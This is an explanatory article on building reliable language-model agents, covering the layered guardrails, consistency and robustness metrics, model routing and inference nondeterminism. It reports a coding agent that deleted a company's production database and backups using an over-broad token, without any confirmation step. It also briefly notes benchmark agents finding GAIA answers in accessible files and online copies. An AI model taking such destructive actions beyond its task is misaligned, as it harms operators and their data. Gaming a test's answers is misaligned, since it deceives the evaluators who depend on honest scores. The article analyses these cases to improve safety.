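# Layered reliability engineering for agents built on language models

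## What an agent is and what the four layers are

Layered reliability engineering is a way of building software agents on language models so that a model's mistakes don't directly take effect. A language model is a program trained on large quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model run in a loop and connected to tools, which let it take actions such as cancelling a flight or deleting a file. Models make mistakes, and no one has found a way to prevent them all, so engineers add four layers around the model: careful instructions, fixed checks on its actions, a way to send doubtful cases to a person, and a full record of each run. They hope the whole system will be more reliable than the model alone. Reliability here means, roughly, how consistently and predictably the agent does its task and how limited the harm is when it fails.

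### The agent loop

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, reduce the loop to three steps: plan, act and observe, then repeat. On their definition a system without this loop is not an agent at all, however clever its answers. One turn of the loop, in more mechanical detail, goes like this:

1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the context. This is the text the model will work from: standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions.
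2. The model produces more text. It may be a message to the user, or it may be a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function with named arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number.
3. The harness reads the tool call and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or the harness cuts it off.

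The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, so the model never acts on the booking system directly. The rest of the subject depends on having ordinary code between what the model proposes and what happens.

Such code is most useful between steps 2 and 3, when the harness holds a proposed action that has not yet taken effect. The code can test the action, refuse it, or hold it until a person approves, a pause that Reid and colleagues call an approval checkpoint. The harness also controls which tools the agent has, and a tool can have its own limits, such as a login that can read records but not delete them. Code can clean a tool's result before it goes back into the context, and a counter running over the whole loop can halt an agent that has taken too many steps or spent too much money.

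### Why the same request can end differently

A language model generates text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. Each drawn token becomes part of the text that the model continues, so a small difference early on can lead to a quite different ending. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but not always all of it, because the way servers schedule the arithmetic can cause tiny numerical differences that change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

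In an agent the variation spreads further, because a different tool call brings back a different result, and the model works from that result on its next turn. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent handling a certain kind of request cancels a booking too early 2% of the time. A tester who tries the request ten times has about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong, but an airline that receives 5,000 such requests should expect about a hundred wrong cancellations. Cognizant's *Building Confidence in Agent Networks* (2026), a company blog post about a testing tool, treats this variability as a natural consequence of how language models work, so the tool lets developers run a test many times and set the share of runs that must pass.

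Variation matters more in agents because they act as well as write. A reader may notice a wrong sentence before it does harm, but a wrong action has already happened by the time anyone reads about it. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into a credential problem during a routine task and deleted a storage volume that held the company's production database, along with its recent backups. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, according to Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*.

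The story comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who relied heavily on the agent's own explanation of what it had done. That explanation is just more text from the model, so it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane also complained that the agent had found an access token with blanket authority over the company's cloud storage, and that no code anywhere asked for confirmation before the deletion. This complaint doesn't depend on the agent's explanation. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* reported early on that PocketOS had recovered only a partial backup, with large gaps. According to Landymore, the cloud provider later restored everything, but nothing in the agent's own set-up had made the deletion reversible.

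### The four-layer scheme

In March 2026 VentureBeat published *Testing autonomous agents*, a guest article by software engineers Madhvesh Kumar and Deepika Singh. It sets out four layers.

The first layer is choosing the model and writing the prompt. Kumar and Singh advise using the best model one can afford and giving it examples and constraints, but call this layer "foundational but insufficient". Crane's agent ran on a leading model with explicit safety rules in its configuration, and The Indian Express quotes him as concluding that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

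The next layer is deterministic guardrails, which are tests written in ordinary code that give the same result whenever the input and system state are the same. These tests use long-established tools. A schema defines an action's required fields and their allowed values, an allowlist specifies the permitted resources, and pattern matching catches malformed values. The agent proposes each action in the required format, and code validates it before anything runs. If validation fails, the harness sends the error back to the model, which can use it to try again.

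Kumar and Singh describe the confidence and uncertainty layer as the experimental one. They want the agent to state its doubts before acting, for example by noting that an email could be a request to delay a project but could also mean something else. The system carries out high-confidence actions, sends medium-confidence ones to a person for review (called escalation), and blocks low-confidence ones with an explanation.

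The last layer is observability and auditability. Kumar and Singh log the entire exchange with the model, including the prompt, the response, the surrounding context and the temperature, so that when something goes wrong, engineers can reconstruct what happened. They also use the logs to improve the agent.

The four layers act at different times, so the word "layer" is slightly misleading in suggesting a series of barriers. A better model or prompt makes bad proposals rarer. Only the fixed checks and the confidence signal act between a proposed action and its execution. Logging is useful mostly afterwards.

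Kumar and Singh's evidence is their own experience. They give no failure rates and don't compare agents with and without the layers, so the article is best taken as a proposal from people who build these systems. One useful example comes from a pilot in which an agent managed executives' calendars. Someone wrote in a Slack message, "let's push this if we need to", and the agent treated the remark as an instruction and rescheduled a board meeting.

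That case shows why the scheme includes more than validation. A schema would accept a request to move a real meeting to a free slot, because the request is well formed. Kumar and Singh call the agent's interpretation plausible, but the agent had no sign that the message could be read another way and no person to ask.

A more academic version of the idea had appeared the previous December in a book chapter, *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025). Nowaczyk claims that reliability is "first and foremost, an architectural property", meaning that it comes from how engineers divide a system into parts, what they let pass between the parts, and which monitors they build around them. He summarizes this as "models propose, architectures dispose". In his worked example, an agent looks after electric vehicles. When a battery overheats, a language model drafts a hypothesis and a plan,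 and a separate gateway validates the plan's commands and runs a simulation before any command is sent. If the predicted risk is over a set limit, a supervising component permits a reduction in the vehicle's power that an operator can reverse. If any check fails, the system sends no command and refers the case to a person.

Nowaczyk agrees with Kumar and Singh on most of the practical advice. Kumar and Singh start with the model and add protection outwards, while Nowaczyk treats the model as one component among several and gives much of his attention to the tools. He wants narrow permissions, operations that are safe to repeat, and "compensating actions" that undo an earlier step when a later one fails. None of the four layers covers undoing earlier steps. Kumar and Singh do discuss permissions and a daily risk budget, in which reading a record uses 1 unit, sending an email 10 and starting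 a vendor payment 1,000, but they treat both separately from the layers.

Nowaczyk's thesis is easy to overstate. He argues for it from established designs and the vehicle example, and he grants that individual models matter. They matter because an architecture that only approves or rejects proposals cannot supply good ones. If the model's plans are mostly bad, a strict gateway will prevent harm by blocking them, but the agent will get nothing done.

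### One cancellation, followed through the layers

An airline's customer-service agent is a convenient example because its actions are familiar and several research groups have worked on the same one. It can look up, change and cancel bookings and start refunds. It comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a standard set of test tasks, or benchmark, in which an agent must serve airline customers under a written policy. The most important rule here is that the agent may not cancel a trip once any part of it has been flown. In that case, according to the successor benchmark, *τ²-Bench* (2025), the agent "cannot help and transfer is needed", meaning a transfer to a human. For trips not yet begun, the policy allows cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason.

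The policy also contains a warning to the agent: "The API does not check that cancellation rules are met". (An API is the interface through which one program sends commands to another.) In the basic set-up, the rule about flown flights appears only in the policy text, so the booking software does not apply it if the model calls `cancel_reservation` on a trip that is half over. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests the same kind of agent on emotional customers, gives the agent the whole policy as its system prompt.

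Suppose a passenger bought an economy return ticket with insurance three weeks ago. Her outbound flight left yesterday. She writes that she is not up to travelling any more and would like to cancel and get her money back.

The harness sends the policy and her message to the model, which proposes a lookup. The result shows the cabin, the insurance and the dates of both flights. Most of these details support cancelling, and only the flight dated yesterday counts against it. A well-written prompt can make that date harder to miss. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) writes the rule as a procedure that requires at least one ground for cancellation and then, as a "final veto", requires that no flight has already departed. On most runs, a good model with this prompt would transfer the passenger to a person. Suppose on this run it asks her to confirm,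 gets a yes, and proposes the cancellation.

The fixed checks run at this point. Three recent systems have turned this airline's policy into code. *NOMOS* (2026) attaches a test called `has_flown_segment` to the cancellation function. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires an earlier lookup of the reservation and blocks cancellation of flown trips independently of the other conditions. *Soteria* (2026) uses formal logic to require that every cancellation follow a lookup of the same reservation and a check confirming that none of the same flights had been flown. Under any of these systems, the call fails no matter how sympathetic the passenger's message is or what the model wrote about it. The harness returns the reason for the refusal, and the model should then propose the transfer.

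Such code works only if it interprets the rule correctly. The prompt in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* tests whether a flight has departed by comparing flight dates with the current time. But in *τ-bench*, a flight marked "delayed" has not taken off, so a check built on that comparison would always count a plane still at the gate three hours late as departed. The confirmation rule in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* has a similar problem. It requires an explicit yes from the customer before any change to a reservation but accepts one from anywhere in the conversation, so a yes to an extra suitcase would apparently also authorize a cancellation.

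Suppose she makes the same request two days earlier, before either flight has left. The flown-flight check now lets the call through, and the insurance is on record, so the agent only has to decide whether her reason counts. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* encodes the policy as covering health and weather. "Not up to travelling" might mean that she is ill, or that she has changed her mind, and no field in the booking record settles which. An agent built to Kumar and Singh's scheme would state both readings, rate its confidence as middling and send the case to a member of staff, who could ask her. If she had mentioned a hospital admission, the cancellation would probably have gone ahead without human review. The scheme depends on the model expressing doubt in the cases where it is wrong.

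On both days the harness writes a trace, a time-ordered record of the prompt, her message, the lookup result, each proposed call, the result of each check, the stated doubt and the staff member's decision. If a refund for a flown trip gets through, an engineer can use the trace to see whether the lookup returned yesterday's flight, whether the check ran, and what data it used. The trace can't prevent the cancellation, but it might help the airline stop the payment. Under an earlier wording of the policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), refunds reach the customer in five to seven business days, so the airline has about a week to catch the mistake if someone is reading the traces.

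## How reliability differs from capability

Capability is what an agent can do. Benchmarks usually express it as accuracy, the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly, and often run each task only once. An accuracy of 90% is useful information for an airline with a customer-service agent, but the airline still doesn't know whether a passenger who asks the same question tomorrow will get the same answer, or whether the failures are clumsy emails or refunds for flights that people have already taken. Reliability covers both the consistency of the agent's answers and the severity of its failures.

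### Four dimensions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other industries judge dangerous equipment, and found that these four concerns recur under different names.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. An inconsistent airline agent might approve a refund request in three runs out of five and deny the same request under the same policy in the other two. Consistency also applies to the steps the agent takes and the cost of each run.

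Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change in ways that shouldn't matter. The flight database might start returning "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", a lookup might time out, or a customer might make a few typos.

Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence indicates when it is likely to fail. Safety here means only how often the agent breaks the rules it works under and how much harm results when it does. Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks and the larger question of whether the agent's goals are good.

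*Defining AI Agents* (2026) uses "reliability" more narrowly, to mean consistent performance over time and across repetitions, and treats robustness separately. The broader sense is more useful for judging layers, because most layers don't make an agent more consistent. For example, a fixed check that blocks cancellations of trips already flown improves safety, and sending doubtful cases to a person works only if the agent is predictable.

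### Two agents that both score 90%

Suppose two agents, one unsteady and one steady, each complete 90% of an airline's test tasks on average. The unsteady agent has a 0.9 chance of success on each attempt at any task. The steady agent always completes the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, which might be every booking that includes an infant. Both will score about 90% on a test that runs each task once.

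If each agent runs every task eight times, the unsteady agent gets any given task right all eight times with probability 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. For the steady agent, the share of tasks with eight successes is still 0.90. *τ-bench*, the airline benchmark, introduced this measure as pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. On pass@8 the unsteady agent scores almost 100%. That figure is useful to a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that works, but not to an airline passenger, who gets only one run.

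Rabanser and colleagues use a related measure, outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which the agent completes a task, that task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The unsteady agent scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64 and the steady agent scores 1. Half the difference between 1 and the score is the chance that two runs of the same task end differently, which is 18% for the unsteady agent.

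An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure means little unless accuracy is reported with it. The measure also comes out too high with only a few runs, because they can agree by luck. With five runs per task, the unsteady agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64.

The steady agent is much easier to build around. Once the airline notices the problem with infants, it can send all such bookings to staff, and the agent will be right on everything that remains. The unsteady agent's failures could turn up anywhere, so someone has to check every action or accept that one in ten will be wrong.

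Consistency isn't always desirable. As Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge, an agent that helps people brainstorm would be worse if it produced the same ideas every time. There seems to be little reason to want varied outcomes from an agent that cancels bookings, though varying the steps it takes might help it get past an obstacle.

### What repeated testing has found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They also used 26 of the 50 original airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

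Their protocol has each agent attempt every task five times, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. Each task then comes back in altered forms:

- GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrites the request five ways, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but the same information.
- The tools return the same data under different field names and in different date and time formats.
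- The harness injects faults, such as timeouts and server errors, into 20% of tool calls.

After each task, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also reads the record of the run, looks for broken rules and grades how serious the violations are.

Over the 24 months the models span, accuracy rose steadily while the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while the open web gives an agent many more ways to go wrong, though they don't claim to have shown this.

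Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA*, a results page from the same team, lists an agent with 75% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.64, so two runs of the same question end differently roughly a fifth of the time. An agent with 20% accuracy scored 0.72, presumably because it failed so regularly. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task and doesn't always choose the same one.

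Rewording caused more trouble than the other alterations. Most of the recent models handled it on the airline tasks, but the accuracy of several fell sharply on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few tools to choose from, whereas a web agent can start a completely different search.

Almost all the models did well when tools failed, and Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle technical faults well but have trouble with phrasing. But the fault test was mild. In their published pseudocode, the harness retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error, and the retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of working. About one fault in ten remains after all three, so errors reach the agent on about 2% of calls. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave during a real outage.

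On predictability, recent models estimate their overall success rate better than older ones did. They are also somewhat better at telling their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the safety score has the same weakness. An agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on 10% of tasks gets 0.975, and so does an agent that commits the worst kind (severity 1) on 2.5% of tasks, though most airlines would not consider them equally safe.

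### How much weight the findings can bear

The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, every agent already has a robustness score between 0.84 and 0.99, so a third of the average has little room to rise. An agent that always claims to be 100% certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so some of the small gain in "reliability" is really a gain in accuracy. Outcome consistency alone is better evidence of a gap between reliability and accuracy than the combined score.

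Results for individual models are also noisier than their three decimal places suggest. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Share of runs with no rule broken | 94.9% | 93.6% |

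This looks like a large gain in accuracy with a slight gain in consistency, which fits the paper's thesis. But five runs on each of 26 tasks would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5% or 60.3%. All the accuracy, consistency and violation figures do fit 78 runs, or three per task. If the team used three runs per task, the runs agreed on 20 of the 26 tasks for GPT-5.2 and 21 for GPT-5.5, so the improvement in consistency comes from one task. The apparent decline in rule-following comes from one more run with violations (five instead of four). The general pattern across 15 models and the larger GAIA set is more convincing than any comparison of this kind.

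Rabanser and colleagues list other limits. They used a single harness for each benchmark, and a different one might produce a different profile. A language model graded safety, and its grades have reliability problems. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy.

Princeton also reports that agents could find GAIA's answers in several ways, including in a file they had access to and in online copies of the benchmark. The team says it has closed these routes. The original formula for outcome consistency had an error that gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. The team used that formula in an earlier draft, which covered 14 models and which it introduced in Normal Tech's *New Paper*, so the draft's consistency figures are too low to compare with the current ones.

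The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, and the team notes that it had not yet been able to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unknown whether the most recent models are more consistent on these measures. Other researchers have started to adopt the approach. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends much the same measures but advises against combining them into one score, which seems the better practice given how much the combined score can conceal. It also recommends that testers set the minimum acceptable results before any runs begin.

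### Why long tasks are harder

The airline tasks are fairly short. If an agent needs 50 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. An error rate that seems trivial in a demonstration can therefore ruin a long job.

The 61% estimate assumes that errors are independent and never repaired, and neither assumption is safe. Agents can notice an error message and try again. If the agent catches and fixes half its mistakes, the success rate rises to about 78%. Errors in many steps also don't matter much. An unnecessary lookup takes a second or two, while a wrong cancellation can lose someone a seat.

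Whether errors are independent greatly affects how often an agent finishes a task without one. Suppose an agent makes no errors on nine in ten 50-step tasks, but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth. It still averages 99% accuracy per step, but it finishes about 90% of tasks without error, compared with 61% if its errors were independent. With the same average accuracy, the share of error-free runs can be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, to 99%, if any run with an error has errors at every step.

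The calculation can also be too optimistic if the 99% comes from short tests. An early mistake can stay in the context and lead to others, so the agent does worse at step 40 than at step 4. Rabanser and colleagues point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became erratic in long conversations in 2023 until Microsoft limited their length. They list the growth of errors over long runs as an open research question, and their experiments don't measure it.

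METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures an agent's capability by the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five. If failures arrived at a constant rate per minute of work, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of 77 minutes and a 99% horizon of three and a half minutes. These figures are illustrations, not predictions, because the constant rate is the same simplification as before. They show that an agent's 50% horizon can be far longer than the tasks a business would trust it to do unattended. And because a horizon averages over many tasks of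 similar length, even the 80% figure doesn't show whether the agent performs consistently when it repeats the same task.

### What a reliability claim has to state

Engineers in other fields define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think it is too early to apply this definition to agents. There is no agreement on what counts as a failure, no fixed set of demands on an agent, and no stable conditions, because the software and users around it keep changing. They prefer to measure behaviour now and develop the formal theory at the same time.

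Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, evidence, and an operating envelope, meaning the users, inputs, tools and conditions it covers. "Our agent is 90% reliable" is not valid by this standard because it includes none of the three.

A proper reliability claim for the airline agent might define a failure as any run that leaves the booking database in the wrong state or changes a reservation without the customer's consent, even if the customer is happy with the result. The envelope would cover written English requests about existing bookings, under the current policy and tools, from customers who aren't trying to trick the agent. The evidence would be a stated number of runs of this exact system and their outcomes.

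The two positions are closer in practice than they seem. Nobody can list every situation a general-purpose assistant might face, but an airline's agent has a written policy and a short list of tools, so the airline can define failure for itself without waiting for the field to agree on a definition.

Gathering the evidence takes the most work. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the usual 95% confidence, the airline needs about 300 runs in a row without a failure, and the result applies only to the mix of requests it tested. Pan and colleagues add that evidence goes out of date. If someone edits the prompt, swaps the model or changes a tool, the airline has to retest whatever the change might affect. This is reasonable because a few typos can lower an agent's accuracy, but many companies change their prompts far more often than they could repeat a large test.

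Incident counts also need a denominator. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions when self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. Ranking the companies by total events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile. Operators of agents would have to record a comparable measure of use, such as hours of work or number of tool calls. If an airline reports "only four wrong cancellations this month", readers can't tell how reliable its agent is without knowing how many cancellations it handled.

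Pan and colleagues also add to the list of dimensions. They include recoverability, which is whether people can detect and undo failures, and governability, which is whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and they count it as a success when an agent recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands over to a person. Crediting these handovers is sensible and easy to do. Judging the reasoning is harder because, as Pan and colleagues warn, the reasoning a model writes out may not be what produced its answer.

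### Would a capable enough agent be reliable anyway?

One might object that the difference between reliability and capability is temporary, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim certainty every time. On this view, engineers should wait for better models instead of measuring the defects of current ones.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the logic but call it practically vacuous because it holds only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Until agents reach it, two with the same accuracy can still differ in reliability, as the steady and unsteady agents do.

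The objection has some merit, because accuracy sets a minimum for outcome consistency: 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The room for inconsistency therefore shrinks well before an agent becomes perfect. Rabanser and colleagues overstate their case when they call all four dimensions "independent of raw capability", and the moderate gains on the airline tasks suggest that better models are somewhat more reliable. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, similarly argues against treating higher benchmark scores as proof that the problem of compounding errors is solved, or the remaining errors as proof of a lack of progress.

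An agent's accuracy on a test can differ from its accuracy in use. It can score 99% on requests that testers wrote neatly and do much worse on the ones customers send. Accuracy also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that both succeed 80% of the time. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. If both improved to 99%, each would still fail fifty times in every 5,000 jobs, and it would still matter a great deal which one the company had installed.

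## What choosing a better model can and cannot settle

Kumar and Singh advise using the best model one can afford. An operator who follows this advice must still decide which model to use, which version of it, and what the agent should do when that version changes or stops responding.

There may be no single best model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) compared eight models on five sets of test questions, and the most accurate model differed from one set to another. An airline therefore has to test each candidate several times on the kind of request the airline handles.

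### Versions, upgrades and outages

Developers often offer a model under both a general name, which points to whichever version is current, and a dated name, which refers to one fixed version. The airline can decide when to upgrade if it uses the dated name, a practice called version pinning. This works only until the developer retires that version, and an operator that has put off testing a replacement then has to do it by the developer's deadline.

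Before upgrading, the airline should run a regression test, which gives both versions the same requests to find any that the old one got right and the new one gets wrong. A higher overall success rate can hide these failures. If the old version completes 900 of 1,000 test requests and the new one completes 930, the new version may have fixed 60 and broken 30. Suppose the airline has been sending bookings with infants to staff because the old version always failed on them. If the new version handles those but fails on group bookings, staff will keep checking infant bookings and miss the group bookings that now need checking.

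Small losses are also hard to detect. The airline would need about 1,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% at the usual 5% significance level. Few companies will do that for every upgrade, so it makes sense to concentrate the runs on actions where mistakes are expensive.

A fallback is a second model that the harness calls when the main one times out or returns an error. Suppose the main model is available 99.5% of the time and completes 90% of tasks, while the fallback completes 80%. Overall completion is 89.95%, so a monthly average barely shows the fallback's lower rate. During an outage, however, the failure rate doubles from 10% to 20% for every customer. The fallback may also take over a half-finished job and repeat a step, which is one reason Nowaczyk advises making operations safe to repeat. A cautious airline could let the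 fallback look up bookings but leave cancellations to staff.

Few measurements of fallback have been published, so operators mostly have to measure it themselves by cutting off the main model during a test. Pan and colleagues cite similar experiments, in which researchers injected faults into an agent's network connections and found that reliability depended on the software around the model as well as on the model itself.

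### Routing

Routing means sending each request to a suitable model, usually to save money. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) criticizes most router benchmarks for assigning one model to a whole task and ignoring the separate calls within an agent's run.

*AgentRouter* (2026) does measure those calls, on 2,400 tasks of 4 to 12 steps. One of the routers it tests, RouteLLM, chose at each step between GPT-4o and a much cheaper model. Costs fell by 31.4%, and the agent completed 94.2% as many tasks as it did using GPT-4o for every step, a net loss of about one success in seventeen. With an average of 7.8 steps per task, an extra failure rate of 0.8% per step would be enough to cause that loss. The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because the models are old and RouteLLM is a baseline for the paper's own router. The paper measures completion, cost and delay, but not how serious the extra failures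 were.

*SWE-Router* (2026), a paper on coding agents, argues that choosing a model from the opening request alone often carries a large unavoidable error, and that a router should also read the first part of the run. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) also uses the run so far, to decide when to switch permanently from a cheap model to a stronger one. On 67 data-analysis tasks, it had a higher success rate and a lower average cost than three other learned routers, though its small advantage over SWE-Router could be due to chance.

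### Cascades

A cascade tries the cheap model first and calls an expensive one only if the cheap model's answer looks doubtful:

1. The harness sends the request to the cheap model.
2. The cheap model returns an answer or proposes a tool call, and the harness obtains a confidence score for it.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, the harness accepts the result and stops.
4. If not, the harness sends the request to the expensive model and uses that result instead.

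In an agent, the harness must check the score before it runs the tool call, because the expensive model can't take back a cancellation.

A cascade's accuracy depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the cheap model is right on 800 of 1,000 requests, and the harness accepts 720 of the right answers and 60 of the wrong ones. Those 60 requests never reach the expensive model, so even if it were perfect, the cascade would still be wrong 6% of the time. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) makes the related point that a rule for passing requests on doesn't, by itself, provide a statistical check on the errors that each stage accepts.

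In Bouchard's experiments, good two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points and usually nothing.

Bouchard also derives a formula for how much using the score improves accuracy over passing on the same number of requests at random, averaged over every possible number. For each model, p is the share of requests it gets right, and A is the chance that a request it gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both values of A use the cheap model's score. The gain is p(1 − p)(A − 0.5) for the cheap model minus the same quantity for the expensive one.

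For example, a cheap model that is right 70% of the time, with A at 0.8, contributes 0.063, which is a gain of 6.3 points if the score gives no information about the expensive model's mistakes. If the expensive model is right 85% of the time and the score predicts its mistakes too, with A at 0.75, the gain falls to about 3.1 points. Such a score mostly measures how hard the question is, so the harness spends money passing on many questions that both models get wrong.

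Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) ran into this problem in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*. To decide which questions to pass to a large model, they asked a small model each question several times and measured how much its answers differed in meaning. On school maths problems, this signal separated right from wrong answers well, with A at 0.871, and improved accuracy by up to nine points over passing on questions at random. It also did well on artificial arithmetic problems, but counting the digits and operations in the question worked just as well. Passing on questions about obscure facts helped little because the large model couldn't answer them either.

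The signal can also cost more than it saves. If one sample from a small model costs 1 unit, ten samples cost 10, and one call to a model twelve times as expensive costs 12. When the harness samples the small model ten times on every question and then sends 30% of questions to the large model, the average cost is 13.6 units per question, so using the large model every time would be cheaper.

These experiments used questions with known answers, but an airline has no answer key for live requests. It would have to set the threshold using past cases that staff had checked, and set it again whenever either model changed.

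### Why temperature zero doesn't make runs identical

An agent's runs can differ because the software samples tokens at random, because tools return different data, or because the provider has changed something. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, but the probabilities can vary slightly between runs.

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does a huge number of additions for every token.

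Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that a language model can give different results for the same input mainly because the server's batch size varies. The server handles requests from many users together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The same batch would give the same result every time, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Engineers often blame parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but the paper shows that this explanation is mostly wrong.

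The tiny differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model choosing between "know" and "have" as its next word. The probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91% on one run but 46.64% and 46.65% on another, so the model chose the other word and its answer changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise found that the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

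Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a 30-problem maths competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations, or fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. The changes in individual answers largely cancel out over a large test, but the answer to a single request can still change with the hardware or batch size.

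Keeping the order of additions fixed solves the problem but slows the model. According to a forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab found that 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers before this change and one after it, while the time for a speed test rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. Customers who rent a model from a developer can use such an option only if the developer provides it. Setting a random seed is no substitute, because a seed controls only the random draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

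This affects regression tests too. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these tests typically assume identical outputs at temperature zero. A test that passes today may fail tomorrow only because the server load changed, so one run per request isn't enough.

### The argument that a better model is enough

Some people would rather wait for a stronger model than build checks around a weak one. For a better model to make the other layers unnecessary, four things have to be true:

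- Failures become rarer as models become more capable.
- They become rarer fast enough for the job.
- The model that customers get is the one that the operator tested.
- The operator can tolerate the failures that remain.

There is good evidence that better models fail less often. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most capable models from each developer broke the fewest rules, and that models trained to reason before answering were generally more reliable. The main exception is consistency, on which smaller models often match or beat larger ones.

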